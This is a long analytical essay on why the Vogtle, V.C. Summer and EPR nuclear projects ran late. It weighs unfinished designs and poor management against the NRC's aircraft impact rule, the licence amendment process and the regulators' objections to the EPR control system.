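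William Jacobs, who monitored the construction independently for years, gave a shorter list of causes in his testimony. In November 2026 Matt Bowen and Rama Ponangi of the same Center published a review of it, which nuclear-news' *Insights into Construction Delays at the Vogtle Nuclear Plant* (2026) summarises. Jacobs blamed an impossible schedule, companies that did not follow the NRC's quality requirements, and a design that was incomplete at the start and kept changing. Bowen and Ponangi count more than 12,000 design changes during construction, according to EcoPortal's *Nuevo informe de Columbia analiza las dificultades que retrasaron la ampliación* (2026). That total does not show how many changes were for safety, but if the design was incomplete, many would have been necessary whatever the regulator did.

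Factory-built sections, or modules, caused trouble early on. They should have saved time, because factory workers can build walls while the foundations are still being dug. But the main factory, at Lake Charles in Louisiana, had never made anything to nuclear standards. In the second half of 2012, contractors had to repair welds of the wrong type. In August 2013 the monitor reported that the factory had still not shown it could make acceptable parts for CA20, one of the large modules. Both details come from the *Vogtle Fact Sheet* (2017) by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, which cites the monitor's reports.

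The factory's problems came from design as well as welding. Engineers changed some designs after production had begun and drew others that the factory could not realistically build. According to Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*, modules arrived late, incomplete or both, and missing quality paperwork held up some shipments. When one large module is late, everything that fits inside or above it has to wait.

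### The bankruptcy of Westinghouse

Westinghouse and its construction partner had agreed to build Vogtle largely at a fixed price, so they bore most of the risk of an overrun. A fixed price protects the buyer if the contractor knows what it has to build. When the design is unfinished, the two sides argue over who pays for each change. E&E News' *Southern’s path to ‘first’ new reactor filled with pitfalls* describes commercial disputes that ended in a huge lawsuit, and complaints from the contractors that the owners were "too involved" in details.

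EDF's contracts at Flamanville had the opposite weakness. They made no allowance for foreseeable problems and offered no incentives to control costs while the design was incomplete, and prices rose steeply. Neither kind of contract worked well when the parties signed it before the design was complete.

Westinghouse was also trying to support eight AP1000s at once, four in China and four in America. In late 2015 it agreed to buy the nuclear business of its partner, Chicago Bridge & Iron (CB&I), and hired the engineering company Fluor to help with construction. The purchase ended much of the quarrelling but left Westinghouse with more of the losses. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2017.

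When Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took over the Vogtle project, it inherited an abandoned module factory, incomplete quality records and equipment that had sat for years, sometimes without proper maintenance. The original estimates had also assumed that other plants would share the costs of engineering and the module factory. Utilities had once applied to build seven pairs of AP1000s, but after work on V.C. Summer stopped in July 2017, Vogtle's was the only pair left. The Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023) describes these problems. The group's engineers monitored the later years of the project for the staff who represent customers before Georgia's utility regulator, so they had some reason to look for waste.

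They thought from the beginning that Southern Nuclear's dates, November 2021 for Unit 3 and a year later for Unit 4, could not be met. In June 2018, based on how fast crews were installing pipe and cable and how long testing would take, they forecast that Unit 3 would enter service between August and December 2022 and Unit 4 between the same months of 2023. The forecast made no allowance for surprises. Both units were later still, but the forecast was much closer than the company's. This is good evidence that poor performance made a long delay predictable without any new safety requirement.

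### Inspections left for later

Southern Nuclear tried to recover time by testing equipment before crews had finished the surrounding work. Electricians would pull a single cable to the component that testers wanted to test, instead of pulling all the cables in a tray together. When they came back for the rest, they often damaged the first cable or had to reopen seals in the walls. Managers also hired more workers than they could keep busy. They wanted 13 weeks of work packages ready at any time but had only three to six, so crews stood idle for thousands of hours.

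The most damaging shortcut was postponing inspections. Southern Nuclear counted electrical work as complete before inspectors had checked it. By March 2022, the number of incomplete electrical inspection reports had grown from roughly 20,000 to more than 25,000, and the company could not load fuel until these reports were complete.

The inspections found real faults as well as missing paperwork. American standards require a plant to keep the cables of its separate safety systems apart, so that one fire or flood cannot disable two of them. Electricians had often run these cables too close together, which the monitors blamed on a lack of training in the rules. Correcting the cables disrupted other work. Hot functional testing runs the plant at operating temperature without fuel. A typical American plant starts loading fuel about six months after this testing begins, but Unit 3 took 18 months.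 The extra year is about a seventh of the unit's total delay.

Southern Nuclear's progress reports hid the problem. In the year to January 2022, reported progress rose from 91% to 96% and the owners spent about $2.4bn, but the estimated cost of finishing stayed at $2.7bn. Apart from the effects of COVID-19, the monitors attribute nearly all of the final $4bn of the overrun to bad management. Their judgment covers only the years after the bankruptcy, when the plant was already years behind its original schedule.

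### What Bechtel found at V.C. Summer

The best contemporary record of an unfinished design comes from V.C. Summer, where two AP1000s were never completed. In August 2015 lawyers for the owners hired the construction company Bechtel to assess the project. Its staff spent about six weeks on the site, two and a half years after the first concrete was poured. Bechtel's *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016) later became part of the state utility regulator's files.

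Westinghouse said it had finished the detailed design that April. It meant that it had issued drawings for purchasing and construction, not counting the control system and about 4% of the other work. CB&I, which designed the rest of the plant, said its share was 82.5% complete. Bechtel thought 15 to 18 months of steady design work remained. More than 1,000 holds on drawings also kept crews from using parts of the design that Westinghouse had already issued.

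Many of the drawings available to crews were impractical. Engineers had specified steel reinforcement so complicated and tightly spaced that workshops repeatedly asked for changes. Between May and September 2015, these requests arrived faster than engineers could deal with them. Westinghouse had also made the walls of the main steam pipes thicker than necessary, so CB&I had to redesign the supports. Meanwhile, equipment ordered for the original schedule stayed in storage longer than its makers had planned, and Bechtel could not tell whether some of it would need replacing.

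Bechtel blamed the contract for some of this. Westinghouse and CB&I seemed to have little commercial reason to help the owners, and engineers were slow to answer builders' questions. The engineering group at South Carolina Electric & Gas, the lead owner, had 17 people to oversee about 790 at the two contractors. By contrast, Bechtel found that the known requests for licence amendments were being managed well and that the NRC was working to meet the construction dates.

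These findings call for some caution. Bechtel relied largely on information from others and saw the contract only with important terms blacked out. It also sells the kind of project management it advised the owners to add. But its account of the missing drawings rests partly on the contractors' own figures, which they had an incentive to present favourably.

The owners did little to warn the public. A November 2015 draft of the report included an assessment that the reactors would not be ready in time, but the final version left it out, according to Utility Dive. Utility Dive reported when the findings became public that the owners had kept promoting the reactors as a cost-effective source of power for months after the final report. Westinghouse's bankruptcy then ended the owners' protection against rising costs, and they abandoned both reactors four months later.

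### Whether quality rules turn small faults into long delays

Defenders of the regulatory explanation can accept nearly all of this evidence. They can say that every construction site has bad welds and missing records, but that on an ordinary site a foreman corrects the weld in an afternoon and nobody looks for the record. Olkiluoto lost eight weeks over concrete that would have performed safely. At Vogtle, NRC inspectors cited the company for having no process to verify that it had dealt with cable-separation faults inside a panel, though they rated the finding as having very low safety significance.

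The regulator has accepted part of this complaint. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* concludes that the agency's activities did not unnecessarily delay Vogtle, but the NRC was assessing itself, and "unnecessarily" does not rule out delays that it thought worthwhile. NRC staff also found that their inspection programme had been too prescriptive, because inspectors could not easily change their plans when the construction schedule moved.

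The builders' critics reply that quality rules were in the contracts from the start, and that companies chose to check the work late. Inspecting a cable is easy on the day it is installed, but a year later the inspector may have to remove other equipment to see it. NRIC's *Recent QA Experience from Vogtle* (2024) advises future builders to correct quality findings promptly and warns that organisations can rely too heavily on paper reviews because their staff are reluctant to inspect work in the field. Many faults were also serious enough to need repair whatever the regulator required. At various times, between 40% and 80% of the components tested at Vogtle failed.

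Unit 4 offers a partial test of this view, because its builders worked under the same rules but corrected many of the bad practices from Unit 3. The company had planned to finish Unit 4 12 months after Unit 3, but finished it nine months after. This suggests better management helped, though the gain was modest and the crews also had more experience by then.

The delay from correcting faults under strict rules can't be divided into fixed shares for workmanship and rules, because it depends on both together. Suppose, for illustration, that a poor builder makes 100 faults, that strict rules mean each takes ten days to correct, and that crews correct them one at a time. The project loses 1,000 days. A good builder who made only 20 faults would lose 200 days under the same rules, and so would the poor builder if looser rules let it correct each fault in two days. Either change would save 800 days,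 so it would be correct to blame 80% of the delay on bad workmanship and equally correct to blame 80% on the rules. An auditor who attributes all 1,000 days to bad welding has chosen to treat the strict rules as normal.

### What the view predicts

If the builders were mainly at fault, a company that starts with finished drawings and experienced suppliers should come much closer to its schedule under the same safety rules. Relaxing the rules should do little to reduce delays for a company that starts without them. New projects that also start construction before the drawings are finished should run late too, even with a different design and regulator.

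A case in Canada fits this prediction. In November 2026 Ontario Power Generation announced that its first small reactor at Darlington would miss its October 2030 start date and its C$7.7bn budget. The company gave its supplier's unfinished engineering as the main reason, according to nuclear-news' *Ontario Power Generation (OPG) Acknowledges the West’s First SMR is Behind Schedule* (2026). However, an owner has a motive to blame its supplier, and the company has not yet said how long the delay will be.

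*Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (2025) predicts that overruns will shrink as builders repeat a standard design, but people who blame late safety changes predict the same. The first Chinese AP1000s are a better test of the two explanations. Westinghouse was still working on the design when construction began, so if unfinished designs cause delays, these reactors should have been late even without new demands from the Chinese regulator.

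The biggest threat to this view is Rod Adams's claim that the aircraft rule kept engineers from finishing the AP1000's drawings.

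## The aircraft impact rule, the shield building and the AP1000 licence

According to Adams, American builders started work on the AP1000 without a finished design because of a late safety rule. Federal records support one part of his account, that a rule about aircraft crashes led Westinghouse to redesign the building around the reactor after the NRC had certified the original design. But Westinghouse was already changing other parts of the plant for its own reasons, and the NRC's formal objections to the new building concerned ordinary hazards such as earthquakes and severe weather.

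### Which came first

The dates of the two certificates and of Westinghouse's application come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *AP1000 Design Certification Amendment* (2011), the notice that gave the amended design legal force. Most of the remaining dates come from other NRC documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2006 | The NRC certifies the AP1000 |
| 26 May 2007 | Westinghouse applies to amend the certified design |
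| 3 October 2007 | The NRC proposes an aircraft rule that would exempt plants using certified designs |
| October 2008 | The NRC begins regular talks with Westinghouse about a new shield building |
| March 2009 | Georgia's utility regulator approves the Vogtle project |
| 12 June 2009 | The NRC publishes the final aircraft rule, without that exemption |
| 15 October 2009 | The NRC tells Westinghouse that the shield building needs changes and tests |
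| 30 December 2011 | The NRC certifies the amended design |
| 10 February 2012 | The NRC licenses Vogtle 3 and 4 |
| 30 March 2012 | The NRC licenses V.C. Summer 2 and 3 |
| March 2013 | Crews pour the first nuclear concrete at both sites |

Westinghouse and a group of utilities had been preparing changes since late 2005, before the NRC had finished certifying the original design. The 2006 certificate left some parts of the plant, including the piping and the control system, without finished designs, and described only how engineers would design them and what tests the result had to pass. Westinghouse now wanted to supply the missing designs, correct mistakes and settle questions that each utility would otherwise have had to answer separately.

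The NRC's notice identifies 15 changes that mattered for safety and were unrelated to the aircraft rule. For example, Westinghouse changed the reactor coolant pumps and made room for 889 spent fuel assemblies instead of 619. It also extended the earthquake analysis to plants built on soil. Vogtle stands on soil, so its owners needed that change whatever the NRC decided about aircraft.

During the review, in December 2010, the NRC's independent advisory committee also found an error in the containment cooling analysis that the agency had certified in 2006. When Westinghouse corrected this and some other errors, its calculated peak accident pressure rose from 57.8 to 59.2 pounds per square inch, just over the limit of 59. Westinghouse brought the figure back under the limit by counting the heat that steel gratings already in the design would absorb. The correction took up part of the final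 year of the review.

### What the aircraft rule required

The 2007 proposal would have made designers assess what would happen if a large airliner hit their reactor, and reduce the effects as far as practicable. It would have exempted four already certified designs, including the AP1000, and new plants that used them. The NRC only encouraged the makers of those designs to comply.

The final rule, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in June 2009, replaced the word "practicable" with a definite test. A designer had to show that after an aircraft crash the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would stay cooled or its pool would stay intact. The design had to achieve this with less reliance on operators. The NRC also ended the exemption for new plants. Westinghouse's 2006 certificate remained valid, but a utility could no longer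 use it to obtain a licence unless the plant met the aircraft rule.

The American nuclear industry had itself suggested the new test. Its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, preferred it to a limit on radiation doses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Analysis of Public Comments on Consideration of Aircraft Impacts*. The NRC ended the exemption partly because people with widely differing views on nuclear power told it that the public would have more confidence if every new plant complied.

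This was a late safety change for Vogtle. Georgia's regulator had approved the project's budget and schedule three months earlier, when the only published version of the rule would have exempted it. Adams reports that an unnamed senior NRC official told him Westinghouse had received clear warning and should have revised its design sooner.

Although the legal obligation came late, Westinghouse had already started some of the redesign. The NRC had been discussing the revised shield building with the company since October 2008, according to the agency's *NRC Informs Westinghouse of Safety Issues with AP1000 Shield Building* (2009). They also held a two-day public meeting about it in March 2009, which the agency recorded in its *Summary of a Category 1 Public Meeting Held With Westinghouse Electric Company* (2009).

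### A steel wall filled with concrete

The AP1000's shield building blocks radiation and flying debris. Unlike the shield buildings at most other plants, it also helps cool the containment vessel, by supporting the water tank on its roof and guiding air past the vessel. It therefore has to keep working after an earthquake or a tornado.

In the 2006 design the whole building was reinforced concrete, which crews make by fixing a cage of steel bars in place, putting up temporary moulds, pouring the concrete and removing the moulds. Westinghouse replaced most of the wall with steel-plate composite modules, each made of two parallel steel plates joined by tie bars. Crews stand each module up and fill the space between the plates with concrete. The plates act as the mould and then stay in place as reinforcement. Because they cover both faces, the wall is also less likely to shed pieces of concrete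 when something hits it. The structure is about three feet thick, according to Westinghouse's *ACRS Concludes AP1000 Maintains Robustness of Previously Certified Design and is Safe*. Westinghouse kept ordinary reinforced concrete for the roof and for the foot of the wall.

A composite wall is strong only if its steel plates and concrete move together. If the plates came away from the concrete, the wall would bend more easily, much as a stack of loose planks bends more easily than a solid beam of the same depth. The joint with the ordinary reinforced concrete is also difficult, because the forces in the plates have to pass into reinforcing bars there. The NRC concluded that existing codes did not fully cover such modules, so Westinghouse could not prove the wall's strength with standard calculations alone.

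In its letter of 15 October, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) told Westinghouse to show that each module would act as a single unit and that the joint with the reinforced concrete would hold. It also wanted a test or a proven method of analysis for the ring that anchors the roof to the wall. It based these demands on long-standing rules about engineering standards and natural hazards, and did not cite the aircraft rule. The head of its office for new reactors said publicly that Westinghouse had yet to meet "fundamental engineering standards".

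Even so, the aircraft rule and the earthquake questions are connected. In Electricity Forum's *Westinghouse plant design rejected*, Ed Cummins, Westinghouse's vice president for regulatory affairs, said the company had redesigned the wall to withstand an airliner's impact, and that this change made NRC staff doubt whether the wall could withstand natural hazards. He also planned to test full-scale models of small parts of the structure. Adams drew the same connection that week in Atomic Insights' *Unintended Consequences* (2009), so his argument is not just hindsight.

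The aircraft rule caused the dispute in the sense that the NRC would have had no new wall to question if Westinghouse had kept the 2006 one. But the rule did not require Westinghouse to use steel modules. A more heavily reinforced concrete wall might have taken longer to build but less time to approve, because engineers already had an established code for it. Westinghouse also took a long time to produce convincing evidence. As late as April 2011, NRC staff found that the company had not documented how the building would cope with an earthquake in extreme cold. They also found that it had calculated how water would slosh in the roof tank using a different method from the one it had promised. Neither correction required a change to the building.

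Some staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were never convinced by the shield building. In a formal dissent, which the NRC published, one of them argued that the design did not meet key parts of the American concrete code and that nobody had shown the building could absorb the energy of an impact or an earthquake. The dissenter also argued that approving it would hold the AP1000 to a lower standard than other designs, although its shield building mattered more. The NRC considered these arguments and concluded that the building was safe.

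The redesign moved work from the site to the factory. Workers no longer had to tie reinforcing bars for most of the wall, but welders had to make large steel sections accurately enough to fit together. Adams concedes that the new building was somewhat easier to construct than the old one, and that its sections fitted without much rework. CA20, the module from Lake Charles that was so troublesome for Vogtle, was not part of the shield building. The rule therefore caused delay mainly during design and licensing.

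### How much of Vogtle's delay the rule explains

Vogtle 3 entered service 88 months after the date that Georgia had approved. The lowest documented estimate of the aircraft impact rule's contribution is seven months, which would be 8% of that delay. The estimate is based on a schedule change in 2012, when Georgia Power moved both units back seven months and blamed the late approval of the design, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle making good progress despite delay*.

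The aircraft rule may have delayed the certificate by less than seven months, because the amendment contained many other changes. If those changes would have held up the certificate for just as long, the rule added no delay. This is unlikely, because the NRC kept reviewing the rest of the amendment while Westinghouse worked on the shield building.

*Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes new reactors, provides a middle estimate. It says the Vogtle licence took about three and a half years when people had expected two to two and a half, and attributes the difference largely to the AP1000's late certificate. The extra 12 to 18 months equal 14% to 20% of Unit 3's delay, although here too some of the time was due to the other changes.

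Counting all the time between Georgia's approval in March 2009 and the amended certificate in December 2011, as Adams does, gives an upper bound of 33 months, or 38% of the delay. This estimate is certainly too high, because the NRC would have needed some of that time to review the amendment and the licence anyway.

A delay of about a year seems the most reasonable estimate. ENR's *AP1000 Reactor Design Issues Concern NRC* reports that Shaw, Westinghouse's construction partner, expected no delay to certification after the October 2009 letter, but the certificate arrived 26 months later.

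All of this time was lost before crews poured the first nuclear concrete, so it is not part of the roughly 125 months that Unit 3 then took to build.

Adams would reply that the damage appeared later, in the unfinished drawings. This is plausible, but Bechtel's findings at V.C. Summer limit how much it can explain. In the autumn of 2015 Bechtel estimated that 15 to 18 months of design work remained, which would have taken engineers to around the start of 2017. If the aircraft rule had delayed the engineers by the full 33 months, then without it, at the same pace, they would have finished in the first half of 2014, about a year after construction began. Construction could also have started earlier, because the licence would have come sooner. The rule probably left the drawings less complete when construction began, but the design would have been unfinished even without it.

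### Changing the design after the licence

Once Vogtle had its licence, its owners needed both an amendment and an exemption to depart from Tier 1, the top-level description of the design. They could change most of Tier 2, the supporting detail, without the NRC's approval, but they needed an amendment to change the parts the NRC had marked as Tier 2*. The materials, connections and tie-bar spacing of the shield building's modules are Tier 2* because the NRC had relied on those details when it approved the wall.

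This system caused trouble within weeks. In February 2012 crews began placing steel reinforcing bars for the foundation under Unit 3's reactor. In March the NRC found that the contractor's arrangement of the bars did not match the certified design, and installation stopped until August.

*Post-Combined License Part 52 Implementation Self-Assessment Working Group Report* (Luehman, 2013) reviewed the case for the NRC. The agency's inspectors had found that the arrangement broke the concrete code for nuclear structures and that the company had changed Tier 2* details without permission. The company thought it had permission under a note in the certified design, which allowed builders to use the design shown, "an equal design, or a better design". NRC staff thought the note covered only small differences in dimensions, while the company thought it covered more general changes. They also disagreed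 over what "typical" meant on a drawing of a wall. The report identified the failure to follow the code as the root cause, but also found that unclear wording had slowed the NRC's decision.

Other problems with the foundation followed. NC WARN's *Vogtle Nuclear Construction Faces Additional Delay Based on Miscalculations in Foundation Concrete* (2012) reports that the company asked for a looser standard less than two months after receiving the licence, because it had misjudged how the soil would compact. NC WARN is a campaign group that opposed the project, but it quotes the company's letter. The company also asked to raise the upper limit on the foundation's thickness (Southern Nuclear Operating Company, *Nuclear Island Basemat Thickness Tolerance*). In August it applied to change the concrete and reinforcement details. The following January it asked to change how crews anchored some of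 the reinforcing bars (Southern Nuclear Operating Company, *Basemat Shear Reinforcement Design Details*), and a separate proposal in the Federal Register (2013) dealt with their spacing.

When the NRC issued the licence, the builders expected to pour nuclear concrete in three to five months, according to ENR's *Feds Approve New Nuclear Powerplant Units in Georgia*. They poured it in March 2013, eight months after the latest date they had expected. These eight months probably overlap with the seven that Georgia Power blamed on late certification, so adding them together would be wrong.

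This second delay happened because the contractor had not followed the concrete code already in the licence, not because of a new safety requirement. Adams points out that the redesigned shield building changed the earthquake analysis and the foundation design, so some of the later corrections may result from the aircraft rule. But the approval system clearly made the mistake more expensive, because even a sound alternative arrangement of reinforcing bars needed a federal agency's approval.

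### Amendments by the hundred

By August 2023 the NRC had dealt with 195 requests to amend the Vogtle licences, or about 17 a year. More than half also needed an exemption from Tier 1. Bowen and Ponangi counted more than 12,000 design changes, so if each request covered a single change, fewer than one change in fifty needed an amendment, although some requests covered several.

Kelli Roberts, who managed the final inspection requirements for Vogtle's operator, gave approval times in a presentation to the NRC, *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*. The average time from application to approval was 223 days, the median was 184 and the shortest was 52. The NRC counts only from the date it accepts a request as complete, and by that count the average review lengthened from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016. Senior managers then set a target of 180 days, and reviews became faster.

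These figures don't show how long construction waited. Many reviews ran at the same time, and crews usually had other work to do. Before the NRC finished its full review, a builder could also ask whether it objected to a change. If the NRC did not object, the builder could continue at its own risk, and would have to undo the change if the NRC later refused the amendment. The NRC says it almost always decided by the date the builder had requested.

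The industry thinks this record leaves out much of the disruption. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Experience with Making Changes during Construction under Part 52* describes builders changing the order of their work, moving crews and postponing tasks while they waited for approval. A company that expects a six-month review will request a date six months away, so the NRC can meet every requested date and still hold up the work. Neither the NRC nor the institute has estimated how many months this disruption added to the whole project.

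Some amendments had no plausible effect on safety. The NRC admits that the company needed permission to edit a document's bibliography, because the agency had classed the entire document as Tier 2*. In another case, pipes in Unit 3 leaked or vibrated after crews had loaded the fuel but before the reactor had ever run. The licence conditions would have made operators change the state of the plant before repairing the pipes, because the conditions were written for a core that had been running at full power. The company obtained urgent amendments in January and February 2023 to avoid this, then arranged more suitable start-up conditions for Unit 4.

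There were so many amendments partly because certification was rushed. Late in the review, the NRC issued guidance on which design changes Westinghouse had to include in the amended certificate and which it could put off. Westinghouse then shortened its list. An official quoted in Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* recalls that designers and customers were already collecting mistakes and construction difficulties that they would need to correct. Corrections that did not affect the safety findings could wait until after licensing, so the NRC fixed the design while a large backlog of known changes remained.

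### The final inspections

The list of inspections, tests and analyses in Unit 3's licence originally had 875 items. The company and the NRC reduced it to 398 by combining or deleting items. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2022) argued that future lists should be shorter from the start, because some items repeated each other or restated existing regulations.

The final decision took little time. Vogtle's operator told the NRC on 29 July 2022 that Unit 3 had passed everything on the list, and the agency gave its approval five days later. Approval for Unit 4 took eight days. Staff had checked most of the paperwork in advance and were ready to work evenings and weekends. The newer licensing procedure prevented a long wait at this stage, as it was meant to.

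The regulator's fees were also a small part of the cost. The NRC estimates that it billed the operator for about 320,000 hours of work on the two units. At an assumed $300 an hour, that would be $96m, or less than 1% of an overrun that Reason puts at more than $15bn. These fees do not include the cost of regulation stopping other people from working, which can be high.

### Was the rule worth it?

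In 2009 the NRC described the aircraft rule as an extra margin that designers could build in cheaply at an early stage, and it never claimed that plants needed the rule to be adequately safe. It already required operators to have plans for large fires and explosions, whatever the cause. It exempted plants that already had a construction permit, because changing a partly built plant could be an unwarranted financial burden. Vogtle had no such permit, but it already had a certified design, a budget and a completion date, so the change did not come at an early stage.

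The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated the rule's costs in 2009 but did not quantify its benefits. The agency's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) explains that the estimate mainly covered the aircraft assessment and the NRC's own review. It assumed that large reactors already had containments strong enough to give them considerable protection. The estimate therefore gave little weight to the kind of redesign and delay that followed at Westinghouse.

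A rough calculation shows what the benefit would have to be. Suppose the redesign and delay cost $1bn for two reactors that will each run for 60 years, and that a crash releasing radioactive material would do $200bn of damage. Ignoring discounting, the rule pays for itself if the chance that it prevents such a disaster is at least

1bn / (2 × 60 × 200bn) ≈ 0.00004

per reactor per year, or one in 24,000. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that would mean one prevented disaster every 240 years. These inputs are only illustrative, and spreading the same design cost over 20 reactors would make the required chance ten times smaller. Whether the rule was worthwhile depends on how likely a successful attack is, how well the old wall would have withstood it, and how many AP1000s utilities build. The NRC's analysis did not answer these questions.

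The rule may soon expire. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to attach expiry dates to some of its regulations. The agency included the aircraft rule that December, withdrew that part in January 2026 after objections, and tried again in April. Under the present text, the rule lapses on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, for up to five years at a time. The agency has promised a full analysis of costs and benefits, with public comment, before removing it. Reason magazine was wrong to report that the NRC had scrapped the rule in January.

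The objectors included the states of New York and Nevada, the Institute for Policy Integrity and three private citizens. They argued that the aircraft rule makes designers build protection into the plant, whereas the regulation the NRC wants to rely on deals mainly with what operators do after a disaster. The NRC had intended the two regulations to complement each other. The objectors also warned that existing plants could remove features they had added for the aircraft rule, and said the NRC had no cost-benefit analysis to justify ending the rule.

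The NRC agreed that the two regulations have different aims, that plants would find it easier to change their aircraft protection, and that it must complete an analysis before any repeal. But it replied that plants would still have to assess the safety effects of such changes. It also thinks attacks are much less likely than in 2009, because airports and cockpits are more secure. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of its reactor office, concluded in Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) that "the enhancement doesn't outweigh the cost."

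The NRC's argument about new designs could support keeping the requirement as well as dropping it. Many of the small reactors now proposed would have no heavy containment, so protecting them against aircraft would cost more than the agency assumed in 2009. But they would also start with less protection. The NRC answers that such reactors are smaller targets and less likely to release radioactive material violently. That may be true of particular designs, which is a reason to study each one before dropping the requirement.

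### What the 2026 proposals would change

An expiry would do little for the next AP1000, because Westinghouse has already designed the stronger wall, the NRC has approved it, and going back to the old one would mean another redesign. A company planning a new AP1000 has more to gain from Westinghouse's April 2026 application to renew the certificate and add the lessons of Vogtle. The NRC removed a timing obstacle in July, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves Westinghouse exemption request for AP1000 DC* (2026). If the NRC approves the new version, later builders could start from drawings that already include many of the corrections that required amendments at Vogtle.

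On 1 July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules, announced in *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026). Inspectors would concentrate on the systems that matter most for safety, companies could begin some site work once the NRC has accepted an application for review, and builders could choose a different set of quality standards. These changes could let construction start earlier, but the announcement contains no new procedure for changing a licensed design during construction.

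The Nuclear Energy Institute has proposed letting builders make changes as they go along and regularly update the licence documents to match the plant, instead of getting approval for each departure first. That would have avoided the licence amendment for the bibliography. It carries more risk for a foundation, because correcting a mistake after the concrete has set is far harder than moving reinforcing bars beforehand. Concentrating on the most important systems would not have prevented Vogtle's first long stoppage either, since any inspector would include the foundation under a reactor among them.

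## The EPR control system and the 7,000 design changes at Hinkley Point C

The EPR's control system is its closest equivalent to the AP1000's shield building. Regulators in three countries objected to the original version, and at Hinkley Point C the correction led to changes in the ventilation and then in the buildings. But the regulators were applying a long-standing principle, not a new rule. The principle is that a safety system must not fail along with the equipment whose failure it guards against.

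### Two computer systems that could fail together

A reactor's control and instrumentation equipment consists of sensors, computers, switches and displays. Some of it runs the plant from day to day. The rest detects faults, then shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling.

The original EPR used two computer platforms for this work, as the French nuclear safety authority explained during its review of Flamanville (ASN, 2010). Teleperm XS, developed for nuclear plants, protected the reactor in an accident. SPPA-T2000, an ordinary industrial product, handled normal operation and some of the protection.

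In a 2009 letter to EDF and Areva, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then Britain's regulator, warned that the control system's architecture seemed too complex and might stop the EPR from passing the GDA. HSE's nuclear branch later became ONR. One company had originally developed both platforms, and many data links connected them. Some equipment of a lower safety class could write data to equipment of a higher class, whereas British designers normally let information flow only from higher-class equipment to lower.

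The shared origin matters because software can contain errors that stay hidden until a rare combination of events triggers them. If both platforms contain the same error, both may fail at once. Engineers call this a common cause failure. The usual defence is diversity: using two technologies different enough that they are unlikely to share a fault.

EDF and Areva claimed that Teleperm XS would fail only once in every 100,000 times the plant needed it, and SPPA-T2000 once in 10,000. HSE replied that nuclear standards normally accept no claim better than one in 10,000, and that as far as it knew nobody had developed SPPA-T2000 to the standards for nuclear protection systems. Multiplying the two claims gives a joint failure rate of one in a billion, but this is valid only if the platforms fail independently. Suppose they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and that a fraction β of the first platform's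 failures come from an error that also disables the second. The probability that both fail is then

βp₁ + (1 − β)p₁p₂

If β, the share of failures that come from a shared error, is zero, this probability is one in a billion. If β is just 1%, the probability rises a hundredfold, to about one in 10 million. Nobody could show how small β was, because tests may never reproduce the conditions that reveal a hidden error.

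Sizewell B, Britain's newest working reactor, pairs a computer with a protection system that uses no software. Its designers claimed a joint failure rate of one in 10 million for the most frequent faults. EDF and Areva were claiming a rate a hundred times lower for two related computers. EDF and Areva had also studied how much their overall safety figures depended on these claims. HSE concluded from the study that more credible figures would bring the calculated risk close to or above its basic safety levels.

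### Three regulators and two remedies

The regulators ASN, HSE and STUK made their objection public on 2 November 2009 in the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*. They said the original design did not comply with the principle of independence because its control and safety systems had a "very high degree of complex interconnectivity". EDF, Areva and the Finnish owner had agreed to change the design. The regulators expected the countries' solutions to be similar but not identical, and equally safe.

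| Plant | First concrete | Remedy | Regulator's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3 | 2005 | Hardwired backup, and more independence between the two systems | April 2014 |
| Flamanville 3 | 2007 | Some protection functions of SPPA-T2000 duplicated on Teleperm XS | April 2012 |
| Hinkley Point C | 2018 | Hardwired backup | November 2010 for the main points |

A hardwired backup uses circuits instead of software, so a programming error cannot disable it. HSE had suggested one in its April letter, pointing out that Olkiluoto's design already included one. EDF and Areva agreed, and HSE closed the issue in November 2010, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

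At Flamanville, EDF instead copied some protection functions from the industrial platform to the nuclear one, so that they would still work if the industrial platform failed during certain accidents. ASN (2012) accepted this two and a half years after its first formal objection, but left the detailed design for later review.

If the French remedy is equally safe, Britain may not have needed the hardwired system. ONR says Flamanville's design was further along when the regulators objected, so EDF had to achieve a similar result in a different way. That explains why France did not insist on a hardwired system, but it doesn't show that Britain needed one. The reliability figures gave HSE a better argument, because adding functions to Teleperm XS leaves the plant relying on software.

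The different remedies also meant that Hinkley could not be an exact copy of Flamanville. MDEP is a programme in which national regulators compare their reviews of new reactors. Its *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020) reports that the regulators initially had the impression of a standard EPR, but then found that the control systems for Finland, France, Britain and China all differed. It attributes the differences partly to national rules and partly to the preferences of customers and designers.

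### How long the dispute held up Olkiluoto 3

Finland had the longest dispute. According to The Independent, Jukka Laaksonen, then head of STUK, wrote to Areva's chief executive in December 2008 that he had first raised the problem that spring. By then crews had been building for three years. He told Nuclear Engineering International that after almost a year of talks between experts, Areva had still not sent basic documents on how the protection system was organised. He expected the problem to reach the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the project can finish.

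World Nuclear News' *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems* reports that by mid-2010 STUK was satisfied with the proposed changes but wanted clearer documents on how the systems would stay independent. STUK did not approve the overall design until April 2014. The companies therefore needed about two years to find a solution STUK accepted, and almost four more to document it well enough for approval.

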